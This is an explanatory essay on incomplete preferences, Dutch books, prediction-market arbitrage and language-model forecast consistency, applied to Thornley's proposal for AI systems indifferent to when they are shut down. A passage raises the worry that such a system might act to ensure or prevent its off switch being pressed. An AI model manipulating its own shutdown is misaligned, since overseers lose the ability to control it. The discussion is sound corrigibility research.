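Elliott Thornley had a practical reason to resist Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion. He had proposed building AI systems that have no preference about when they are shut down, so that they would not use resources to press or protect the off switch. If such systems tended to fill the gaps in their own preferences, that would undermine the proposal.

Thornley objected that the argument works only because John and David use a short-sighted veto. He proposed a rule he calls Caprice, under which an agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one, and then chooses freely among the rest. With Bets A and B, and Ann's and Bob's expected values in place of the utility functions, the rule excludes only refusing both bets. An agent that refuses A must therefore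 accept B, but its preferences can remain incomplete.

Thornley also denied that missed gains would push an agent to complete its preferences. An agent that can foresee the trades can follow Caprice. An agent that can't foresee them won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their subagents are oddly short-sighted when trading but farsighted when signing contracts. They suggest this could describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences a designer chose in advance.

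Even then, Thornley replied, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between X and Y in two equally likely situations. In the first, it could later exchange Y for an improved X. In the second, it could later exchange X for an improved Y. Always choosing X misses the improvement in the first situation, and always choosing Y misses it in the second. Settling on one option helps only if the designer expects some kinds of offers more than others.

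A committee needs more than foresight to follow Caprice. If the committee has refused Bet A, Ann must let it take Bet B, even though she expects B to lose $5. She and Bob therefore still need a contract, but it only has to rule out taking neither bet.

Thornley would let the agent choose at random among the remaining sequences, but this can leave both Ann and Bob worse off. If they drew lots among A alone, B alone and both bets, each would expect about $3.33, which is less than the $5 from taking both. Each of the three policies is undominated, yet Ann and Bob would both vote against drawing lots. They can toss a coin between A alone and both bets, because a single mixture prior ranks those two equally high, but if they tossed between A alone and B alone, each would expect less than from taking both bets.

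Wentworth thought the real difficulty was that agents do not know which trades will come. Thornley answered that an agent can treat each choice as a gamble on where it will lead. The agent then needs a way to compare gambles, and philosophers disagree about how to do this when preferences are incomplete. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two envelopes contains Bet A and which contains Bet B, and someone adds a dollar to the left envelope. However the coin lands, Ann and Bob would disagree about which envelope had the better contents. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* compares two principles that conflict in cases like this. Under Stochastic Dominance, the agent must prefer the left envelope, because it offers the same chance of each bet plus a dollar. Under Statewise Maximality, the agent may choose the right one, because however the coin lands, it will not prefer the contents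 of the left one. The paper defends Stochastic Dominance. A committee of expected-value maximisers has a further reason to accept Stochastic Dominance, because before the envelopes are opened Ann and Bob both value the left one at $3.50 and the right one at $2.50.

### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) sets out to prove that an agent can avoid dominated plans without complete preferences. He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under this rule, the agent discards every option that it likes less than another, and then any remaining option that it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. Bradley holds that rational preferences need only be Suzumura consistent, not complete or transitive. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if they never form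 a cycle that contains a strict preference.

Petersen adapts this to sequences of choices. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and avoids any that were worse than some other plan at an earlier stage. The extra condition only breaks ties, so the agent never has to act against its current preferences. With Bets A and B, it would start with a plan to accept A alone, B alone or both. If it refused A, it would then have to accept B, because refusing both was worse than another plan available at the start.

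Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and looks ahead never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His results also cover decision trees with uncertain events, although he works with agents whose beliefs are precise and whose preference gaps come from their goals. In one proof, he assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. In another, he drops this assumption for agents that reason backwards from their last choice.

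Wentworth objected that the agent completes all its preferences at time zero, when it picks a plan, and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule halfway between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay to water, since it might walk the other way if given the same choice again.

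Thornley's proposal relies on what the agent would have been equally willing to do, while Wentworth worried about what it would actually do. An agent that had picked a plan in which someone presses the off switch might act to make sure the switch was pressed. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes other conditions to prevent this, but he had not yet worked out how they would combine with his own rule.

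### A different prior for each decision tree

A decision tree sets out the choices an agent may face, in order, and the events that may happen between them. If the agent can flip a coin, any undominated policy for a single tree fits some mixture prior. Wentworth is therefore right that each such policy looks like that of an agent with complete preferences, but the mule can still choose hay in one tree and water in the next.

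If the trees are small enough, such as one per offer, this freedom makes a Dutch book possible again. When the any-member committee buys a ticket near Bob's price and sells one near Ann's, each choice is undominated in its own tree, but together they lose money for certain. A unanimity committee refuses to buy a ticket for 45 cents, as Ann would, and refuses to sell one for 55 cents, as Bob would. Each refusal is also undominated, but together they forgo a sure 10 cents. Both voting rules fit some mixture prior on any single offer, but they fail across offers because the prior changes from one to the next.

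Petersen answers that a later choice continues the same tree. An agent that bought a ticket for 79 cents would remember this and refuse to sell it for 21 cents, because it would then have lost 58 cents when it could have lost nothing by not trading. If the tree includes every offer the committee will ever receive, the supporting line gives the committee a single mixture prior for all of them.

The branches of a decision tree also can't be evaluated separately when chance determines which one is reached. Suppose Ann and Bob both think that the committee is equally likely to be offered a ticket for 45 cents or asked to sell one for 55. Only one proposal will come, so refusing it can't forgo a sure gain. But before they know which it will be, both expect to gain 5 cents from a policy of accepting either, so the policy of refusing both is dominated.

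If the members disagree about which offer is coming, choices that seem to need two priors may fit one. When Ann was 80% sure of Bet B and Bob was 80% sure of Bet A, no contract to accept the bets would have appealed to both. Refusing either bet was undominated, and it fits a mixture prior with equal weights. If Bet A arrives, Bob's weight rises to 0.8 because he gave that offer the higher probability, and the committee's credence in H becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is too high to take Bet A. If Bet B arrives, Ann's weight rises to 0.8 and the credence becomes 0.32, which is too low to take Bet B. Both refusals follow from applying Bayes' rule to the offers, though an onlooker who saw them might think that the committee had no consistent opinion about H.

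An agent cannot plan for an offer it has never imagined. Petersen finds that when new options appear unexpectedly, earlier choices can resolve some of the comparisons the agent had left open, but never all of them. A committee must then bargain again from whatever it now holds, and it may agree on a different prior from last time. It might then miss a gain that a plan that anticipated the offer would have captured.

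Ann and Bob could prepare for unforeseen offers by agreeing on starting weights instead of a list of answers. A standing mixture prior of 0.5, updated by Bayes' rule, would give the committee a price for any ticket on H. But each member would agree to this only if they expected to gain from it. If Ann thought most offers would be tickets at 45 cents, which she values at 20, she would do better to keep her veto.

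## Would competition force the committee toward one prior?

Ann and Bob can agree on a standing price, but each may prefer to keep a veto. Competition might leave them no choice. If bookies ruin committees that bet inconsistently, and rivals collect the sure gains that cautious committees refuse, perhaps only committees that act on one prior will last. The argument needs five premises:

1. Other people will find the bets that exploit the committee, and offer them.
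2. The losses or missed gains are large enough to matter against rivals.
3. Trading or contracting among the subagents is the cheapest repair.
4. The subagents can make such deals and enforce them.
5. The deals leave the committee with one stable prior.

Repeated offers of Bets C and D would eventually bankrupt an any-member committee. A unanimity committee that keeps refusing Bets A and B loses nothing, but it falls behind a rival that accepts them.

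### Arbitrage on a prediction market

On Polymarket, an online prediction market, people trade Yes tickets, which pay $1 if an event happens, and No tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If one trader sells Yes for 40 cents and another sells No for 50, anyone who buys both pays 90 cents for a certain dollar. This is arbitrage, a riskless profit from inconsistent prices. The buyer is the rival, and the two sellers resemble the any-member committee, because each made a trade that looked good but together they are sure to lose 10 cents. Someone who buys neither ticket because the event is too uncertain resembles the unanimity committee.

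Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined 17,218 yes-or-no questions in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They looked for accounts that had traded both sides of a question, or all the likely outcomes of an event, at prices that locked in a profit. They treated trades within about an hour of each other as one attempt. By this count, arbitrageurs made about $39.6 million. The top account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten together made $8.2 million.

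People look for inconsistent prices, at least where simple addition reveals them. Prices can also conflict across markets, such as one on who will win an election and another on the margin. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to compare 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election. After checking the results by hand, they kept 13 pairs whose outcomes were linked closely enough for arbitrage. Traders had made only about $95,000 from these. A committee whose prices for H and not-H don't sum to 1 should expect a bookie to notice, but a subtler inconsistency may go unexploited for a long time.

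The $39.6 million probably includes some luck. A trader who buys Yes for 40 cents and then, after half an hour of news, buys No for 50 has risked a loss in the meantime. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used a stricter test. It counted an account's profit only if the account assembled a complete set of tickets within ten minutes, or bought tickets within about ten seconds of putting them through Polymarket's converter. The converter exchanges some sets of No tickets for cash and other tickets before the event is settled. The paper ignored trades on the two sides of a single question, because Polymarket's Yes and No prices come from the same list of orders. It found $291,424 for the same year. Even without the single-question trades, the earlier total is about a hundred times as large.

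Estimates of how often the gaps appear differ just as much. Saguillo and colleagues found apparent opportunities in 7,051 of their questions, but they compared average prices from completed trades. If nobody had traded a ticket recently, they used a price up to two and a half hours old. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) instead used the offers open at each moment, and found seven exploitable episodes during games across 3,042 basketball markets.

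Some gaps stay open. Gebele and colleagues examined 624 episodes in order-book data from April and May 2026. Of these, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, and most of the rest closed within seconds. Nearly all the profitable gaps in these data were of a kind the converter does not handle, so a trader would have had to hold the tickets until the event was settled. A sure 2% is a poor return if it ties up money for a year, which may be why traders were slow to take it.

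### Bankruptcy and slow growth

Even the generous estimate of arbitrage profit is only about 1% of the more than $3.7 billion that Polymarket's users traded during the 2024 elections. Tens of thousands of people shared the losses, and probably few of them noticed. An any-member committee would bear all its losses itself, and every bookie who learned its habits could take money from it repeatedly.

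Competition among the bookies would reduce the committee's losses. If one offers the committee 21 cents for a ticket on H, another can offer 22 and still expect to resell it to the committee for 79. If the committee always takes the best offer, the bookies will compete until they buy from it and sell to it at almost the same price. On an exchange where others buy at 49 cents and sell at 51, the committee sells at 49 on Ann's vote, buys at 51 on Bob's, and loses two cents instead of 58. It could survive such losses for years with a steady income from other business, but if it lives off its capital, it will still go broke, though more slowly.

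The unanimity committee faces weaker pressure. Suppose it and a rival start with equal capital and earn 5% a year from ordinary business, but the rival earns another 1% a year by accepting pairs like A and B. After 20 years the committee owns 45% of their combined wealth, and after a century it owns 28%. Most boards of directors could tolerate that decline, but it could put a firm out of business if only the largest firm in its industry survives or if it does nothing but arbitrage.

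The rival may not keep its extra 1% either, because other firms want the same gains. Gebele and colleagues found that the typical profit from one use of the converter fell from about a dollar until July 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026. They think growing competition may explain the fall, though changes in the markets may have contributed. A unanimity committee loses less by ignoring sure gains when other firms collect them more efficiently.

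### When it is wise to refuse both sides

The committee is guaranteed $5 only if it gets both Bet A and Bet B. A stranger who offers only Bet A, which loses the committee $10 if H is true, may know that H is true. Even an arbitrageur who plans to take both sides runs some risk, because Polymarket fills orders one at a time and the second offer may disappear before she reaches it.

Market makers, the dealers who post one price for buying and another for selling, deal with better-informed customers every day. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a well-known model of the problem in 1985, and a simple version needs only Bayes' rule. A dealer has credence 0.5 in H. Of her customers, 40% know whether H is true, and they buy a $1 ticket if it is and sell one if it isn't. The other 60% have reasons unrelated to H and are equally likely to buy or sell. The next customer therefore buys with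 probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the customer does buy, the dealer's credence in H should become

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

A ticket a customer wants to buy is therefore worth 70 cents on average, and by the same reasoning a ticket a customer wants to sell is worth 30. The dealer breaks even if she sells at 70 and buys at 30. If she bought and sold at 50, she would lose 50 cents to each informed customer and nothing on average to the others, so she would lose an average of 20 cents a trade.

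The dealer has a sharp credence, but her prices match those of a unanimity committee whose members have credences of 0.3 and 0.7. Both would refuse Bet A, which amounts to selling at 60 cents, and Bet B, which amounts to buying at 40. An onlooker could not tell from these refusals whether the agent had imprecise credences or was just being careful. The online post *Imprecise Probability I* goes further and treats the gap between an agent's two prices as a measure of how adversarial its situation is. It gives the example of a company's shares, whose buying and selling prices move further apart around an earnings announcement, when traders expect new private information to reach the market.

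The similarity ends once trading starts. After a customer buys, the dealer's credence is 0.7, and she now breaks even by buying at 50 cents and selling at 84. A committee that doesn't treat trades as evidence still buys at 30 and sells at 70. It would break even if uninformed customers kept buying and selling in equal numbers, but sellers now get a better price from the dealer. The committee is left with the buyers, who pay it 70 cents for tickets worth 84.

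The gap between the committee's prices also depends on how much its members disagree, which may be unrelated to how many customers are informed. Ann and Bob's prices of 20 and 80 cents would suit a market where 60% of customers know the answer. If only 40% knew it, a dealer with prices of 30 and 70 cents would take all their business. If 80% knew it, Ann and Bob would lose 10 cents a trade.

The risk of meeting a better-informed bettor doesn't justify refusing A and B as a package either, since they can't lose money together, whether or not H is true. Nor does it justify refusing a single bet if a coin toss decides which of the two to offer, because the offer then contains no information about H. A dealer with credence 0.5 would accept either bet, but Ann and Bob would still veto both.

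### Inconsistent forecasts from language models

Language models often give inconsistent probabilities, and several researchers have calculated how much a bookie could win from them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for forecasts on logically related questions. On questions taken from forecasting websites, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the tests that paired a question with its negation. A model failed a test if it was at least as inconsistent as someone who gives a question a probability of 50% and its negation 60%.

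Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked 14 overlapping questions about how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. Andrews and Sarkar then computed the largest profit a bookie could guarantee for each $1 ticket traded. It ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The figure for Ann and Bob's any-member committee would be 30 cents per ticket, because a bookie can make up to 60 cents by trading two tickets, buying one and selling the other.

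These profits are hypothetical, since nobody can trade against the models' answers. The results show that the models have exploitable inconsistencies, some of them large, but these cause no losses unless someone bets on the forecasts. That person would bear the loss and would then have a reason to fix the model or switch to another.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how training can build something like Ann and Bob into one model. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts H and half from one who denies it, and their writing styles identify them 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give H a probability of 0.8 when a question is written in the first author's style and 0.2 when it is in the second's. Both answers correctly predict how the text would continue. But a bookie who chooses the wording can buy at 20 cents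 and sell at 80, and training on more text of the same kind won't close the gap.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, the pressure to be consistent came from the trainer. A small model learned to answer factual questions while a simulated bookie penalised it for inconsistent answers. Over ten runs, the guaranteed profit from asking the same question in two formats averaged 4.1 cents per ticket, compared with 11.6 cents for models trained on the facts alone. Factual accuracy did not fall. An earlier version without a direct reward for accurate probabilities failed in half its runs, and a model could satisfy the bookie by answering 0.5 to everything. The work has a single author and most of the training used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger systems. It does suggest that an agent can become consistent without losing money or becoming better informed.

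### Cheaper repairs

An any-member committee can stop the bookie without bets between Ann and Bob. It could send every order through one trading desk that tracks the committee's total position, buys tickets on H only below 45 cents, and sells them only above 55. Either member can still commit the committee within those limits. The desk rejects Bets C and D, which amount to selling at 40 cents and buying at 60. It accepts Bet A on Ann's vote and Bet B on Bob's, so the committee also collects the sure $5.

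The limits matter more than the record of past bets. If the desk only refused bets that completed a sure loss, a bookie could get it to accept Bet D by adding a lottery ticket, so that the loss was no longer certain. With fixed limits, the committee never pays more for a ticket on H than it accepts when selling one, so no series of trades in those tickets can lose money for certain. If the desk trades on several related propositions, its limits must be consistent with at least one probability function, which is Walley's condition for avoiding sure loss, but they can be consistent with more than one.

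Ann and Bob would have to agree on the limits, but they need no private accounts and no shared opinion of H. Both expect to lose $5 from taking C and D, so both would vote for a desk that refuses the pair. They would not both vote to let one member decide everything. If Bob were in charge, the committee would take D alone. Ann expects that to lose $10, so she would rather the committee took both bets and lost $5.

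For a unanimity committee, the desk could watch for offsetting offers and put them to a single binding vote. Both members would approve A and B together and could keep their vetoes for everything else. Some exchanges already combine offsetting positions for their customers. Gebele and colleagues describe how Kalshi, another prediction market, assesses all of a customer's bets on an event together and releases any money no longer needed to cover them.

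A matching desk can't help when only one offer arrives. In the earlier example, someone offers either to sell the committee a ticket for 45 cents or to buy one for 55. Both members would gain on average from accepting whichever offer came, but one of them will veto it. A rival with a single price of 50 cents would accept either offer and make that gain, so competition does favour a standing price here, provided that the people making the offers are no better informed than the committee.

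Experiments with language models suggest that a central check is enough when the related bets are already known. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, the guaranteed profit almost vanished, without retraining. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped much less, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Paleka and colleagues tried something closer to trade among subagents. Their program asked a model several related questions, treated the answers as prices, and moved them to where an arbitrageur would push them. The model became more consistent on the kinds of question the program targeted, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Checking a short list of related bets takes little computation, but it is harder to know which bets are related, and trading between Ann and Bob would not solve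 that problem.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell ask economists a similar question. Most economists deny that a real market has a "representative agent", a single utility maximiser whose choices would match those of the whole market. If they are right, why has nobody become rich by arranging the contracts that would create one? Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people, and then marketing them. One answer, then, is that this work costs more than the gains from the contracts are worth, in which case the market can stay without a representative agent.

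### Making the deals hold

A bet between Ann and Bob is useful only if both will accept someone's ruling on who won. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a digital token, sometimes with awkward results. According to Saguillo and colleagues, officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but the market could pay out on only one. Many questions that divide a board, such as whether another strategy would have earned more, are never answered.

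The bettors must also have no control over the outcome. Suppose H is the proposition that the company will win its lawsuit, and Ann, a director who helps to prepare the company's case, has sold Bob 120 tickets on H. She will be $120 richer if the company loses, so she has an incentive to weaken the case.

An agreement to vote for both A and B creates no such temptation, but Bob needs a way to stop Ann from vetoing B once the committee holds A. A company can write the agreement into its bylaws or hold one vote on both bets. A person torn between two opinions has no court to enforce an agreement between them and no separate funds for betting on each.

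### One stable prior?

Even if the deals hold, competition does not determine which prior Ann and Bob should adopt. Any single credence between 0.4 and 0.6 leads the committee to accept A and B and refuse C and D, so two committees could face the same rivals and settle on different credences. If the members bet with each other instead, the resulting price depends on their wealth and attitudes to risk, changes as they win and lose, and covers only the propositions they have traded. A contract that fixes starting weights is more durable, but the members may have to renegotiate it when they receive an offer they did not foresee. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining can break down, in which case the committee may keep a policy even though another would be better for every member.

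Competition therefore pushes an any-member committee to stop buying at higher prices than it sells at, and the pressure is strong if the committee trades often with people who know its habits. Competition also pushes a unanimity committee to narrow the gap between its two prices, but only until the gap is about as wide as it needs to be to protect the committee from customers with private information. Neither committee has to buy and sell at the same price. Whether markets eventually drive out traders with inaccurate beliefs is a separate question, because Ann could be coherent and still be wrong about H.

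### The shutdown proposals

If Wentworth and Lorell's argument holds, it is a problem for Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that have no preference about when they shut down. In *Why Not Subagents?* they conclude that designers must either find a way around the argument or give up on using incomplete preferences to make systems safe to shut down. Thornley disagrees because he thinks an agent with foresight can collect sure gains and still keep its preferences incomplete.

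Suppose a system expects to earn $1 and shut down on Monday. Someone offers it $5 and a Friday shutdown. It has no preference between the two, so it keeps what it has. If it had accepted, someone else would have let it swap the Friday arrangement for $2 and a Monday shutdown. The system has missed a sure dollar, just as Ann and Bob's committee misses a sure $5. This would put the system at a serious disadvantage only if it met many series of offers that changed its shutdown date and then changed it back. We can infer little about how common those would be from arbitrage on Polymarket. Thornley's rule would also let the system accept both swaps if it foresaw them, without giving it any preference between Monday and Friday.

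A developer's training could also fill the gaps, even if no rival exploited them. The evidence is mixed and concerns probabilities, not preferences about shutdown. Andrews and Sarkar found that, across the fifteen models, those with more accurate forecasts were usually more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Consistency may therefore be a by-product of general improvement. But in Dragonevskiy's experiments, training a model on facts alone made it much more accurate but no more consistent. A developer who wanted a system to keep its gaps would have to test for them after training, whichever side is right about what agents tend to do.
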